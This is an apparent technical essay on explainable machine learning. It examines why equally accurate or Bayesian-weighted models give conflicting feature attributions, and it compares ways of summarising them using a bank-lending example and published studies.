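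The conversion requires equal priors, cases that are independent given the model, and log loss measured on the same data that determine the posterior. Many studies use accuracy or held-out data instead. The candidates must also be fixed in advance. If a developer first fits each candidate's parameters to the data, the formula favours flexible candidates, and a proper calculation would average over their parameters.

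The likelihood also has to be right. If a clerical error enters each of 100 records ten times, the formula uses n = 1,000, and the relative weight falls from 0.37 to 0.000045 without any new information. A wrong error rate has a similar effect. The bank's example with eight borrowers assumed an error rate of 10%, so each additional correct prediction multiplied a rule's odds by 9, and the posterior for "if A" was 98.8%. With an error rate of 30%, each would have multiplied the odds by only 7/3, giving a posterior of 83%.

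The posterior concentrates on the candidate with the lowest log loss as independent cases accumulate, even if every candidate is wrong. A tiny posterior probability is therefore a good reason to discard a model's explanation only if the likelihood is trustworthy. A developer who doubts the likelihood can reasonably keep a wider Rashomon set, but then has to justify the margin some other way.

### How far a coefficient can move

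Linear regression shows why a small margin can allow large changes in the reasons. Take two features, years in a job and amount of savings, each scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation r between them. The loss is the mean squared error, with no penalty on the coefficients. Moving the two coefficients by δ₁ and δ₂ from their best values raises the loss by

δ₁² + 2r δ₁δ₂ + δ₂²

If the features are uncorrelated, r = 0, and a margin of 0.01 allows δ₁ to be at most √0.01 = 0.1 in either direction. If they are correlated, a change in one coefficient can partly cancel a change in the other. The best compensation is δ₂ = −rδ₁, which leaves an increase of (1 − r²)δ₁². The first coefficient can therefore move by as much as

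√( ε / (1 − r²) )

With a correlation of 0.95 and the same margin, this is 0.32, so any coefficient smaller than that can change sign. Brunet and colleagues derive the range for independent features and show that it widens as the covariance between two features grows.

In a linear model with centred features, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the person's value for that feature. Suppose the best coefficients are 0.2 for the job and 0.5 for savings, and an applicant is one standard deviation above average on both. Her job contributes +0.20 and her savings +0.50, for a total of 0.70. Another model within the margin has coefficients of −0.12 and 0.80. Her total is almost the same, at 0.68, but her job now lowers it by 0.12.

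Developers often add a penalty on large coefficients, known as regularisation. If the loss includes 0.1 times the sum of the squared coefficients, the possible movement falls from 0.32 to 0.19. But this penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, so it reduces the possible movement by favouring small coefficients and adds no information about the applicants.

More data narrow the posterior but leave this Rashomon range unchanged. Suppose the noise has a known variance of 1, the prior is flat, and the best coefficient for the job stays at 0.2. With 100 cases, the posterior probability that the true coefficient is negative is 27%. With 1,000 cases it is 2.4%, and with 10,000 it is practically zero. At a fixed margin of 0.01, the Rashomon set contains models with a negative coefficient at all three sample sizes.

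### Three risk datasets

Brunet and colleagues tested how often this happens with models that a lender or insurer might use. They used three public datasets, on missed credit-card payments, serious delinquency on loans, and car insurance claims. On each dataset, they trained 408 combinations of model type and settings with three random seeds each, which gave 1,224 models per dataset. The model types were logistic regression and two kinds of neural network.

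They then formed two groups of roughly equivalent models for each dataset. The first, representing the Rashomon effect, contained the top 36 of the 1,224, ranked by how well they separated good from bad outcomes in validation data. The second, representing underspecification, contained 100 copies of the best combination, trained on identical data with different seeds.

They calculated Shapley values under every model in each group for 1,000 people whose records they had kept out of training. Some explanations compared the person with the average applicant, and others with 100 randomly chosen applicants. They used the same random samples for every model, so sampling noise could not cause different explanations for two models that computed the same function.

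The table gives two averages over all pairs of models and all 1,000 people. The first is how often two models differed in their three most important features or the directions of those features. The second is how often at least one feature in either model's top five had the opposite direction in the other model. Each cell shows the percentage when the comparison is the average applicant, followed by the percentage when it is the random applicants.

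| Dataset | Top three differ, best 36 | Top three differ, 100 copies | Direction reversed in top five, best 36 | Direction reversed in top five, 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | 83.5% / 79.4% | 72.1% / 51.1% | 62.7% / 54.9% | 20.1% / 9.3% |
| Loan delinquency | 66.9% / 59.9% | 54.1% / 35.6% | 19.5% / 29.0% | 13.5% / 10.4% |
| Car insurance | 78.4% / 76.6% | 48.1% / 43.4% | 34.2% / 23.6% | 2.5% / 0.6% |

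The top three reasons therefore differed in 35.6% to 83.5% of comparisons, and a reason in the top five changed direction in 0.6% to 62.7%. The first measure is strict, because two explanations count as different even if they differ only in which feature comes third. Reversals are more serious, although they include features with a large effect in one model and a negligible opposite effect in the other. Reversals were much rarer among the 100 copies, so most of the worst conflicts came from mixing model types, settings and training samples. In one setting, though, changing only the seed still reversed a top-five reason in about one in five comparisons.

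The models' decisions varied less than their reasons. When the models accepted half of all applicants, two models from the same group made different decisions for 4.35% to 12.7% of applicants. Many people would therefore have received the same decision for different reasons, and some for contradictory ones.

### Confident predictions with uncertain reasons

It would be convenient if uncertainty about a prediction warned of uncertainty about its explanation. Brunet and colleagues tested this with a standard measure of how much a group of models disagrees about a prediction:

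epistemic uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

H is entropy, which is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 bit when it is 50–50. For the bank's applicant with a job and savings, the epistemic uncertainty is zero because all three original rules predict the same chance of repayment. For an applicant with only a job, the rules predict 90%, 10% and 10%. With their posterior weights, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.53 bits.

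In the credit-card and insurance data, epistemic uncertainty was almost unrelated to agreement about the top five reasons, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23. In the loan delinquency data, more uncertain predictions tended to have less consistent reasons, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.58. Epistemic uncertainty may therefore help identify unstable reasons in some datasets, but a low value doesn't show that the reasons are stable.

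Equally accurate models can give different reasons because an attribution depends on how a model's output changes as a person's features change, as well as on its output for that person. Brunet and colleagues illustrate this with 200 small neural networks trained on artificial data with two features. They kept the best 3%, whose accuracies ranged only from 93.3% to 93.6%. For one input, the networks made similar predictions, but those predictions rose most steeply in very different directions. The nearest point where the decision would change can also vary separately, which matters to anyone who wants to know what to do differently next time.

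### Different types of model

The preprint *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compares only models that made the same predictions. In 35.4% of its 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets, the rank correlation between the two models' Shapley values was below 0.5. In one example, a tree-based model and a logistic regression both rate a defendant as high-risk, but the main reason given is prior convictions for the first model and age for the second.

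Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree-based and linear models often did not. Thackshanaramana attributes this to interactions between features. Suppose an outcome depends on education multiplied by experience. A tree-based model can learn that the two matter together, but a linear model has to approximate their joint effect by giving each a separate weight. It may also give weight to features correlated with them. Thackshanaramana argues that this gap persists however much data there is.

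That conclusion needs a qualification, because two models that compute the same function must have the same Shapley values, whatever their type. Thackshanaramana counts predictions as equivalent when the yes-or-no answers match on the dataset. The models can still differ in the scores behind those answers, or in their answers for feature combinations that the Shapley calculation uses but the dataset lacks. The bank's rules differ in the second way, since they agree about almost everyone in its records.

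The preprint also calls the type of model "the structural driver" of the disagreement, which seems too strong. Models of the same type agreed perfectly in an experiment that eliminated training variation, but that would be unsurprising if the models in each pair were nearly identical. In Brunet and colleagues' experiment, the 100 reseeded models were all of one type, and their top three reasons still differed in at least 35.6% of comparisons.

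### EvoXplain and the strength of regularisation

The settings within one type of model can also change the reasons. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (Bensmail, 2026) studied one such setting, regularisation, in logistic regression. The first version, released in December 2025, introduced EvoXplain, which trains a model many times and looks for groups among the resulting explanations. EvoXplain averages the size of each feature's Shapley values over all the test cases, so its explanations are global and cannot directly show how often one patient's reasons would change.

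One dataset described 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. Bensmail split it into training and test data in ten ways and trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each split, with regularisation ranging from very weak to very strong. The models' explanations formed two groups in every split, while average accuracy stayed between 95.6% and 97.6%. In one split, the groups contained 663 and 337 models. The COMPAS data on reoffending also produced two groups in all ten splits, with average accuracy between 68% and 70%.

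The groups sometimes made different predictions. For one malignant tumour, a representative model from one group gave a 72% probability of malignancy and a representative of the other gave 4%. When Bensmail kept the regularisation strength fixed, all 1,000 explanations in each division were practically identical. Correlation between features makes large shifts easier, as in the linear example, but explanations also shifted as the strength varied in artificial data with uncorrelated features.

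The first version claimed that a model's regularisation strength did not determine its group, because both groups contained nearly the full range of strengths. This is hard to reconcile with the experiment's design. Fitting was deterministic, so two models with the same training data and strength should have been identical, as the fixed-strength runs confirmed.

The current version is more convincing. Bensmail trained 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 regularisation strengths on each of 100 divisions of the data. The explanations changed gradually with regularisation strength, and Bensmail no longer describes them as separate clusters. Strongly and weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important genes in 73 of the 100 divisions for strongly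 regularised models and in none for weakly regularised ones. For the gene CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

A biologist who read one such list could therefore mistake the effect of a setting for a finding about cancer. The effect varies by model type. On the same data, an ensemble of decision trees trained with different seeds mostly produced the same explanation. Most copies of a deep neural network also agreed, but a minority gave attributions in the opposite direction.

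### Which kind of randomness matters

A random seed usually controls several things. Apicella and colleagues separated three of them: the network's initial weights, the order of the training data, and which units dropout switches off during training. They trained 100 networks for each factor, varying only that factor, and another 100 varying all three. They repeated this on five datasets with four batch sizes, where batch size is the number of cases the network processes before each update.

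They counted a network as near-optimal if its test accuracy was within a margin of the best in its group, and tried ten margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points. They then compared attributions from four methods, using only pairs of networks that predicted the same class for the same input, and measured the proportion of the most important features that the two networks shared.

On the three datasets of tabular features, varying the initial weights had the largest effect on accuracy. For example, on spoken letters with the smallest batches, the standard deviation of accuracy was 1.6 percentage points when initial weights varied and 0.9 when only dropout did. Fewer networks therefore came close to the best one, which usually made the Rashomon sets smaller. But the networks in these smaller sets differed more in both their predictions and their important features than networks in the sets from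 the other two sources.

This result is stronger than it first appears. Apicella and colleagues measured predictive disagreement as the share of test cases on which any two networks in the set differ. Adding networks to a set can raise that share but never lower it, which favors larger sets, yet the smaller sets scored higher. The size of a Rashomon set is therefore a poor guide to how much its members disagree, just as knowing how many rules a bank considers is little help in judging whether they give different reasons.

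The differences between sources were smaller on the two image datasets, where widening the margin let in many more networks but hardly changed how much their attributions agreed. Near-optimal networks still made different predictions for up to half the test images in CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Apicella and colleagues used one network design for tables and another for images, so they cannot tell whether the data or the design explains the contrast. Their sets contain only networks that their own training procedures reached, and the study has not yet been peer reviewed.

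More training data may help if it includes cases that distinguish between the models. *Can we Agree?* found that explanations within a Rashomon set become more consistent as the sample grows.

### Reconciling the predictions

Some researchers try to make the models in a Rashomon set agree. Haghighat and colleagues start with the 25 best models from a mixed pool and find the pairs whose predictions differ most on validation data. For each pair, they select the cases where one model's prediction is clearly higher than the other's and check which model does worse on them. They shift that model's predictions towards the actual outcomes and the group's average. They keep the shift only if it reduces the model's error, then apply it to new cases where the two models disagree in the same direction.

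On four datasets, covering income, reoffending, moving house and travel time, this reduced the share of cases in which two models' probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The reductions ranged from 90.5% to 99.8%. Accuracy changed by −0.7% to +2.6% compared with averaging the original predictions. This is strong evidence that models can be brought to agree on predictions with little loss of accuracy. The study did not measure explanations, so it does not show whether the models' reasons also became more alike.

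There is no general reason to expect models that agree on a prediction to give the same reasons for it. The bank's three rules already agree about the applicant with a job and savings, so this method has nothing to correct in her case, and the reasons for her approval would still differ. If the bank corrected the rules until they agreed about all four kinds of applicant, they would be the same function and so have the same Shapley values.

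The corrections also make predictions harder to explain. A corrected prediction can depend on how far the model's original prediction was from another model's, so an attribution for the original model no longer describes the whole calculation. Haghighat and colleagues suggest training one readable model to imitate the reconciled predictions, which would give the bank a single model to explain. But several readable models might imitate the predictions equally well and yield different explanations.

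## Ways of reducing many explanations to one

A developer who keeps several models, or a posterior over them, often still wants to show people a single explanation. The usual ways of getting one can give very different results. The table applies them to the approved applicant with a job and savings, for whom the posterior probabilities were 47.4% for "if A", 47.4% for "if B" and 5.3% for "if A and B".

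| Summary | Values of job and savings | Probability of the rules that give these values |
|---|---|---|
| Most probable rule | 1 and 0, or 0 and 1 (a tie) | 47.4% |
| Mean | ½ and ½ | 5.3% |
| Most central sample | ½ and ½ | 5.3% |
| Average of the larger of two clusters | 0.95 and 0.05, or the reverse | 0% |
| 5th percentile of each feature | 0 and 0 | 0% |
| 95th percentile of each feature | 1 and 1 | 0% |
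| Smallest set holding 90% of the probability | 1 and 0; 0 and 1 | 94.7% |

### The most probable model

The simplest choice is to explain only the model with the highest posterior probability. This gives a complete explanation whose parts are consistent, because they all come from one candidate model. Here, though, it would leave out more than half of the posterior probability, and the bank would have to choose between models tied for the highest.

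Breaking the tie can also explain a prediction that the bank did not make. An applicant with a job but no savings has a 48% predicted chance of repaying, so the bank refuses her. If the bank broke the tie in favour of "if A", it would be explaining a rule that approves her, which would not explain the refusal.

For neural networks, developers often use a single network with average weights instead of the most probable network. Bykov and colleagues use this averaged network as the baseline in their experiments. Averaging weights makes sense near one peak of the posterior, but not across separately trained networks, because two networks can compute the same function with their hidden units in a different order. Bykov and colleagues therefore report no baseline for their ensemble.

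### The mean

The mean attribution matches only the least probable rule, but it is the correct Shapley attribution of the averaged predictor. Let F(x) be the total posterior of the rules that predict repayment for applicant x. F is 1 for an applicant with both features, 0.474 for an applicant with only one, and 0 for an applicant with neither. The job's Shapley value is therefore

½ [F(1,0) − F(0,0)] + ½ [F(1,1) − F(0,1)] = ½ × 0.474 + ½ × 0.526 = 0.5

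and the value for savings is the same. The predicted chance of repayment is 0.1 + 0.8 × F, so each feature contributes 40 percentage points to the rise from 10% to 90%.

The mean also fits the bank's decisions. Applicants with only one of the features fall just short of a 50% chance, so a bank that averages its three rules approves exactly the people whom "if A and B" would approve. The mean therefore correctly describes how the combined system treats applicants, though it is still a misleading account of what the bank believes about borrowers.

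This match between the mean and the averaged predictor is no coincidence. A Shapley value is a fixed weighted sum of a model's outputs, so it makes no difference whether one averages the models first or the attributions. Bykov and colleagues state the general condition. Write T for the attribution method, f_W for the network with weights W, and E for the average over the posterior. Suppose that T is linear, which means that the attribution of a weighted sum of functions is the same weighted sum of their attributions, and that T does not itself depend on W. Then

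T[E(f_W)](x) = E(T[f_W](x))

Bykov and colleagues prove that this holds for three methods at almost every input, except where the slope is undefined. The gradient method uses the slope of the output with respect to each feature. Integrated Gradients averages each slope along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies the average by that feature's change from the baseline. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network. The theorem covers its simplest version, LRP-0, in networks built from straight-line pieces. Bykov and colleagues do not mention Shapley values, but the baseline version also meets the condition if every model uses the same baseline. The theorem saves a lot of memory because a computer can explain the sampled networks one at a time instead of holding them all at once.

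The equality fails for nonlinear methods. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that the mean explanation generally differs from the explanation of the averaged prediction when using LIME or the image method Grad-CAM. In their image experiments, Bykov and colleagues mostly use versions of LRP that their theorem doesn't cover.

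The mean attribution can also fail when the attribution and the prediction average different things. The theorem applies to the average of the networks' outputs f_W, but a Bayesian classifier averages the probabilities calculated from those outputs. Suppose three equally probable networks give a case raw scores of 6, −2 and −2, where a positive score favours "yes". The average score is 0.67, which gives a 66% probability of "yes". But the networks' probabilities are 99.8%, 11.9% and 11.9%, which average 41%. The mean attribution of the scores would therefore explain a "yes" when the combined prediction was "no". Attributing the probabilities instead of the scores avoids this.

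Turning a probability into a decision causes a similar problem. With the loan officer's prior, the posteriors are 73.0%, 24.3% and 2.7%, and the mean attribution is 0.74 for the job and 0.26 for savings. Under those posteriors, the bank approves everyone with a job and refuses everyone without one, so savings never change a decision, although they affect the predicted probability.

### The most central sample

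A developer can choose the sampled explanation that is closest overall to the others. Like the most probable model's explanation, it comes from one real model, whereas an average may not match any model's explanation. If closeness means the smallest total squared distance, the chosen explanation is the sample nearest the mean.

In the loan example, the explanation from "if A and B" lies exactly on the mean, halfway between those from the two probable rules. It is therefore the sample nearest the mean, and the method selects it even though its rule is the least probable. The result also depends on chance, because there is a 34% probability that "if A and B" never appears in 20 draws from the posterior, in which case the method returns one of the other two. A central sample works better when the explanations form a single group with small variations, as with a coefficient that is clearly positive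 but uncertain in size.

### Clusters

When the explanations form several groups, a developer can show each group's average and its share of the samples. Bykov and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SpRAy, which puts the attribution maps on a common scale, shrinks them, links each map to its nearest neighbours, and splits the resulting graph into clusters. For one picture of a pair of trousers, SpRAy sorted the maps from a small network with dropout into seven clusters.

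Clustering the explanations preserves alternatives that averaging hides. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (Chen, Yu and Muttaqi, 2026) gives an example that closely resembles the lending rules. Three networks drawn from an approximate posterior all correctly classified a voltage signal containing both a sag (a temporary drop) and flicker (a repeated fluctuation), but their explanations differed over whether the sag, the flicker or both drove the decision.

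The result depends on how many clusters the developer asks for. With three clusters, the loan explanations separate perfectly, and each cluster's share of the probability equals its rule's posterior. With two, the explanation from "if A and B" has to share a cluster with one of the others. If it joins "if A", that cluster has 52.6% of the probability and an average attribution of 0.95 for the job and 0.05 for savings, which doesn't match any rule. Reporting only the largest cluster also brings back the allergy problem, since using finer groups can change which one is largest.

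It is also uncertain what the clusters represent. In the abstract of their 2021 version, Bykov and colleagues claimed to have found that Bayesian neural networks "implicitly employ multiple heterogeneous prediction strategies". In the more cautious 2025 version, they call clustering exploratory and do not assume that clusters match peaks of the posterior, though the old claim remains in one sentence of the introduction. The trousers network had a dropout rate of one half, which accounts for some of the variety among its maps, and a clustering algorithm can divide even a continuous spread of maps into groups.

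### Percentiles

Bykov and colleagues also summarise the maps pixel by pixel. Their intersection map takes the 5th percentile of each pixel's relevance, so a pixel has a high value only if it is relevant to nearly all the sampled networks. Their union map takes the 95th percentile, so a pixel can stand out even if it is relevant to only a small minority of them. *Bayes-PD* (2026) applies similar mean and union summaries to 100 samples from a model of molecular binding. It describes the union as showing features that matter in at least one sample, although a 95th percentile would miss a feature that mattered in only one of the 100.

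In the loan example, the intersection gives both features 0 and the union gives both features 1. The first would suggest that neither feature mattered, and the second that each was responsible for the whole approval. Neither pair adds up to 1, as the two values do in every rule. Because of that fixed total, a high value for the job goes with a low value for savings. Taking each percentile separately discards this link, which is one reason to treat the separate range for each feature with care. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists as an open question whether an attribution should be a distribution at all, and what the distribution for a single feature would then mean.

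Percentile ranges come with a modest guarantee. If five networks come from the same random training procedure, the range spanned by four of them contains the fifth network's value for a given feature at least 3/5 of the time. Chen, Yu and colleagues derive this result and stress that it applies to further draws from the same procedure, which may approximate the posterior poorly. The ranges in BayesLIME and *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) cover only the uncertainty in the estimate for one fixed model. The 2026 method narrows them by choosing better queries.

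### Tests on digits and lung tissue

Bykov and colleagues tested their summaries on handwritten digits placed over random photographs. The background is unrelated to the digit, so an accurate network should rely on the digit. They used 10,000 test images and generated 100 explanations per image with an ensemble of 100 networks, a Laplace approximation or dropout.

Each map has two scores, AUC and mass accuracy. The AUC is the chance that a random pixel on the digit has higher relevance than a random pixel in the background, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Mass accuracy is the share of the positive relevance that falls on the digit. Each cell gives the AUC followed by the mass accuracy.

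| Map | Ensemble | Laplace | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with average weights | – | 0.54 / 0.85 | 0.53 / 0.92 |
| Mean | 0.50 / 0.94 | 0.50 / 0.85 | 0.51 / 0.91 |
| Intersection | 0.16 / 1.00 | 0.15 / 0.78 | 0.17 / 0.99 |
| Union | 0.88 / 0.77 | 0.86 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.87 |

In the ensemble's intersection maps, the share of positive relevance that fell on the digit rounded to 1.00. The union maps ranked the digit's pixels far better but placed more relevance on the background. Bykov and colleagues conclude that the intersection is precise and the union is more complete.

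The intersection's AUC of 0.16 means that the digit's pixels usually rank below the background. The paper attributes this score to the map covering too little of the digit, but leaving most of the digit blank would alone give a score of about 0.5. The digit's pixels would rank below the background if their relevance swung between positive and negative from one network to the next while the background stayed near zero. The same swings would raise the union's score. The union's high AUC may therefore partly reflect where the networks disagree, and not only what they have learned about the digit.

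The intersection is also less reliable under the Laplace approximation than its average mass accuracy of 0.78 suggests. The standard deviation is 0.41, which is what one would get if 78% of the images scored 1 and the rest scored 0. The zeros probably come from maps with no positive relevance.

The second test used a network that distinguished cancerous from healthy lung tissue with about 87% accuracy. Pathologists had marked individual cancer cells in some of the images. The AUC for finding those cells was 0.653 for the network with average weights, 0.664 for the mean and 0.614 for the intersection. It rose steadily with the percentile, to 0.718 at the 95th and 0.720 at the 99th. The standard deviations were all near 0.17, more than twice the largest gain over the network with average weights. They describe the spread of the scores, so they don't rule out a consistent improvement, but Bykov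 and colleagues report no paired comparison that would test for one.

They suggest using high percentiles for screening, where the main danger is missing a small tumour, and low percentiles to direct a pathologist to the areas where the networks agree. This is sensible, but they did not test it with pathologists.

Both tests measure localisation, which is whether the relevance falls where people expect the evidence to be. A map can be faithful to the network and still score poorly on this. In another experiment, a network recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark in the corner of the picture, and the watermark stood out even in the maps that require 95% agreement. A faithful map for that network has to highlight the watermark, which would lower its localisation score. A map that highlighted only the horse would score better and hide the fault. Bykov and colleagues chose localisation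 because the usual faithfulness tests assume one explanation of one model, and they leave extending those tests to future work.

The best summary for localisation also varies between settings. Chen, Yu and colleagues tested an ensemble of five networks on synthetic voltage signals in which the position of each disturbance is known. On the seven types of disturbance that did not fill most of the signal, the mean had the best overlap with the disturbance, at 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the 5th percentile and 0.26 for a single network. But the 5th percentile placed more of its relevance on the disturbance, 19% compared with 15% for the mean. With only five networks, the 5th percentile is the lowest of the five values. For brief spikes, the 95th percentile had a better overlap than the mean. A map of the variance between networks located disturbances poorly, so the networks do not always disagree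 most where the disturbance is.

### The smallest set holding 90% of the probability

Another option is to rank the explanations by probability and add them to a set, most probable first, until their total reaches 90%. For the applicant, the set contains "her job alone" and "her savings alone", which have a combined probability of 94.7%. This method keeps the explanations separate, includes any serious alternative, and shows how much probability is left out.

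The set contains a single explanation only when that explanation has at least 90% of the probability. After one more borrower with only a job had repaid, "if A" had 89.0%, so the set would still include "her savings alone". The set may also not be unique. When the bank added the rule "if A or B", equal shares for job and savings had 82%, and job alone and savings alone had 9% each. Adding either of these two would bring the total to 91%, so including only one would be arbitrary. Including every tied explanation solves this.

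As with the list of most probable explanations, the size of the set depends on the level of detail. Two explanations of the cough cover 90% of the probability if allergy is treated as one kind, but four are needed if it is split into three. Attributions from neural networks almost never match exactly, so a developer has to group them for the set to be informative.

### One readable model in place of many

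Instead of summarising explanations, a developer can replace the whole posterior with one readable model and explain that. Afrabandpey, Peltola and colleagues (2019), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Model Interpretability in Bayesian Framework*, first fit an accurate Bayesian model without worrying about whether anyone can read it. They then look for the small decision tree that minimises

average over cases z of KL[ reference prediction at z ‖ tree's prediction at z ] + α × number of leaves

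where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution stands in for another, and α sets the price of complexity. The cases z can be the training data, for a global explanation, or artificial cases near the one in question, for a local one. In practice, they fit the tree to the reference model's average predictions.

They argue for two steps because, in their view, a prior should express beliefs about the data, while readability is a preference of the user. They object to the prior of Letham and colleagues because it mixes beliefs with preferences.

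On seven datasets, including body fat, baseball salaries and bike rentals, the two-step trees, which are fitted to the reference model, were also more accurate than trees of the same size fitted directly to the data, with one exception. The difference was negligible for the smallest trees. The two-step trees were probably more accurate because the reference model had already smoothed out much of the noise, leaving less for the trees to fit.

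The other results are weaker. Afrabandpey and colleagues say in the abstract that their method produces more stable trees, but when they refitted the trees on resampled data, the improvement was statistically credible on only one dataset. For local explanations of house prices in Boston, the tree's error in imitating the reference model was 2.94, compared with 4.86 for LIME restricted to two features. According to a footnote, LIME with three features does better than the tree, at 2.48. The trees used about two features on average, but they could also split on the same feature more than once, so it is unclear which comparison is fairer.

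A surrogate fitted to average predictions shares the main weakness of the mean, because it describes the combined predictor and leaves out the disagreement among the predictors being averaged. Surrogates that give different explanations may also fit about equally well. On the bank's records, a tree with a single split on the job would imitate the averaged predictions almost perfectly, and so would a tree with a single split on savings. A few unusual records or the way the software breaks ties would determine which tree is chosen.

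Afrabandpey and colleagues can preserve the disagreement between explanations by fitting a separate surrogate to each draw from the posterior. They did this for a network learning to distinguish the digits 3 and 8. Early in training, the upper loop was evidence for a 3 in some surrogates and for an 8 in others. After training, each part supported the same digit across surrogates, and the main difference was how strongly. But the developer then has many surrogates and must still summarise a distribution.

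*Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) avoids the imitation error by using networks that are exactly linear in a small region around an input. Sampling the weights gives a range for each local coefficient. But the samples all share one set of active connections, so the ranges leave out any explanation that needs a different set.

### Selective ensembles

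A system can also decline to answer when its models disagree. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, train several models that differ only in an arbitrary choice, such as the random seed, and take a vote. They then use a statistical test to check whether the leading label's margin over the runner-up could easily have arisen from an even split. If so, the ensemble abstains. With the usual 5% threshold, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of giving an answer that differs from the one most models trained this way would predict.

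The test needs more than five models. If each model were equally likely to vote either way, five models would all agree with probability 2/32 = 6.25%, which is above the threshold, so an ensemble of five always abstains. With ten models, at least nine must agree, and with twenty, at least fifteen.

Black and colleagues tried this on seven datasets from finance, medicine and image recognition. In six of the datasets, at least two individual models with different seeds disagreed with each other on 3.7% to 9.8% of the test cases. In the seventh, a small German credit dataset, the share was 57%. Ensembles of ten or more models never contradicted one another. Ensembles of ten abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in the six datasets and on 29% in the German data. When abstentions count as errors, their accuracy on the German data was 57.6%, compared with 74.6% for an ordinary vote.

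On the German data, two individual models shared, on average, just over one of their five most important features. Black and colleagues also averaged the attributions within each ensemble, and these averages agreed more closely from one ensemble to another. The agreement grew with the number of models in each ensemble.

Only the averages agree, and the individual models may disagree as much as before. Suppose two banks each draw 100 rules from the loan posterior and average the attributions. The job's average attribution would typically be within about 0.05 of ½ at both banks, so their explanations would look stable, but almost every rule they drew would give all the credit to a single feature.

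The ensemble also abstains only when the labels conflict. All three rules approve the applicant with a job and savings, so the ensemble would approve her. Black and colleagues prove that two models can give the same labels but have completely different gradient attributions. They start with any classifier and any unrelated smooth function with bounded values. In each region where the classifier gives one label, they shift the function up or down until its sign matches that label. The shifted function gives the same labels as the classifier but keeps its own slopes everywhere except close to the boundaries.

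A developer could apply the same vote to explanations and withhold the reason when no explanation has a clear lead. With 20 draws from the loan posterior, the test would usually find no winner between "her job alone" and "her savings alone". After the extra borrower repaid, it would usually return "her job alone". But more draws make the test more sensitive, so with 10,000 it would accept a lead of 52% to 48%. The test can identify the more common reason, but the bank would still have to decide how common a reason must be before giving it alone.

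## Whether a single explanation can be faithful

A bank that wants to give the applicant just one reason faces a simple argument that any such reason would be unfaithful:

1. A faithful explanation describes what produced the prediction.
2. A weighted average of many models produces a Bayesian prediction.
3. A single short explanation describes one model's reason.
4. Therefore, no single short explanation of a Bayesian prediction is faithful.

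The conclusion follows from the three premises, but each premise is true of only some systems. Chen and colleagues come close to stating premise 3 in their work on voltage signals, where they note that one network's explanation shows only one of the patterns that similar networks produce.

Premise 1 follows Jacovi and Goldberg in defining faithfulness as how accurately an explanation describes the reasoning behind a prediction. In practice, many researchers use weaker tests, some of which Jacovi and Goldberg trace to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that always make the same decisions, and a surrogate, such as a small decision tree, is unfaithful if its decisions differ from the original model's. Jacovi and Goldberg state the assumption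 without endorsing it. As a claim about computation it is false, because two programs that check for a job and savings in different orders can approve exactly the same people. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) treats output and computation separately for image classifiers. It first optimises how well an attribution controls the output, then examines the hidden computation behind the score.

Matching the output may still be enough for some purposes. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale can be read in more than one way. "Her job" can mean that the approval depended on her job, or that her job was enough to secure it. They argue that the choice between such readings has to depend on the explanation's purpose. If a bank claims only to describe whom it approves, a description that fits all its decisions is faithful, however the software reached them.

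Premise 2 describes an ideal calculation. As Grinwald and colleagues explain, software for Bayesian neural networks draws a finite number of networks from an approximate posterior and averages their outputs. The result is still an average, so this approximation alone does not refute the premise. But a developer may instead deploy only one network drawn from the posterior, or one readable model trained to imitate the average, in which case a single model produces the prediction.

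Premise 3 leaves out explanations of the models' average output. For linear attribution methods, Bykov and colleagues proved that the mean attribution equals the attribution of the mean output. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines a "Bayesian explanation" as a feature's expected relevance under the posterior. Such an explanation hides disagreement between the models, but it can be faithful to their average. A short explanation can also give a reason shared by all the models with substantial weight.

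### Four systems

Suppose the bank averages its three original rules, with "if A" and "if B" tied at 47.4%. It then approves only applicants with both features, so a faithful reason for its decision is "she has a job and savings", not just "she has a job".

Both features are necessary here because the rules are tied. All the rules have the same error rate and the bank approves anyone with a predicted chance of repayment above 50%, so a rule with more than half of the posterior determines every decision. After one more borrower with only a job repaid, "if A" had 89.0% of the posterior. The average then predicts an 81% chance of repayment for applicants with only a job and 18% for those with only savings. "Her job" is now a faithful reason for the approval, although other rules still have 11% of the posterior. If the bank required an 85% chance, however, it would refuse an applicant with only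 a job, and both features would be necessary again.

Now suppose the bank draws one rule at random for each applicant, using the original posterior probabilities, then applies the rule and logs it. If the logged rule is "if A", "her job was enough" is a faithful explanation, because the bank applied only that rule and not an average. The explanation leaves out the draw, which hardly matters to the applicant with both features, since every rule approves her. But the bank would approve someone with only a job 47.4% of the time. If it refused one such applicant and approved a neighbour with an identical application, only the draw would explain the difference. By the bank's own probabilities, drawing rules would make it right about such applicants 50.1% of the time, compared with 52.1% if it always refused them. But it would sometimes lend to them, and so collect the records that could break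 the tie.

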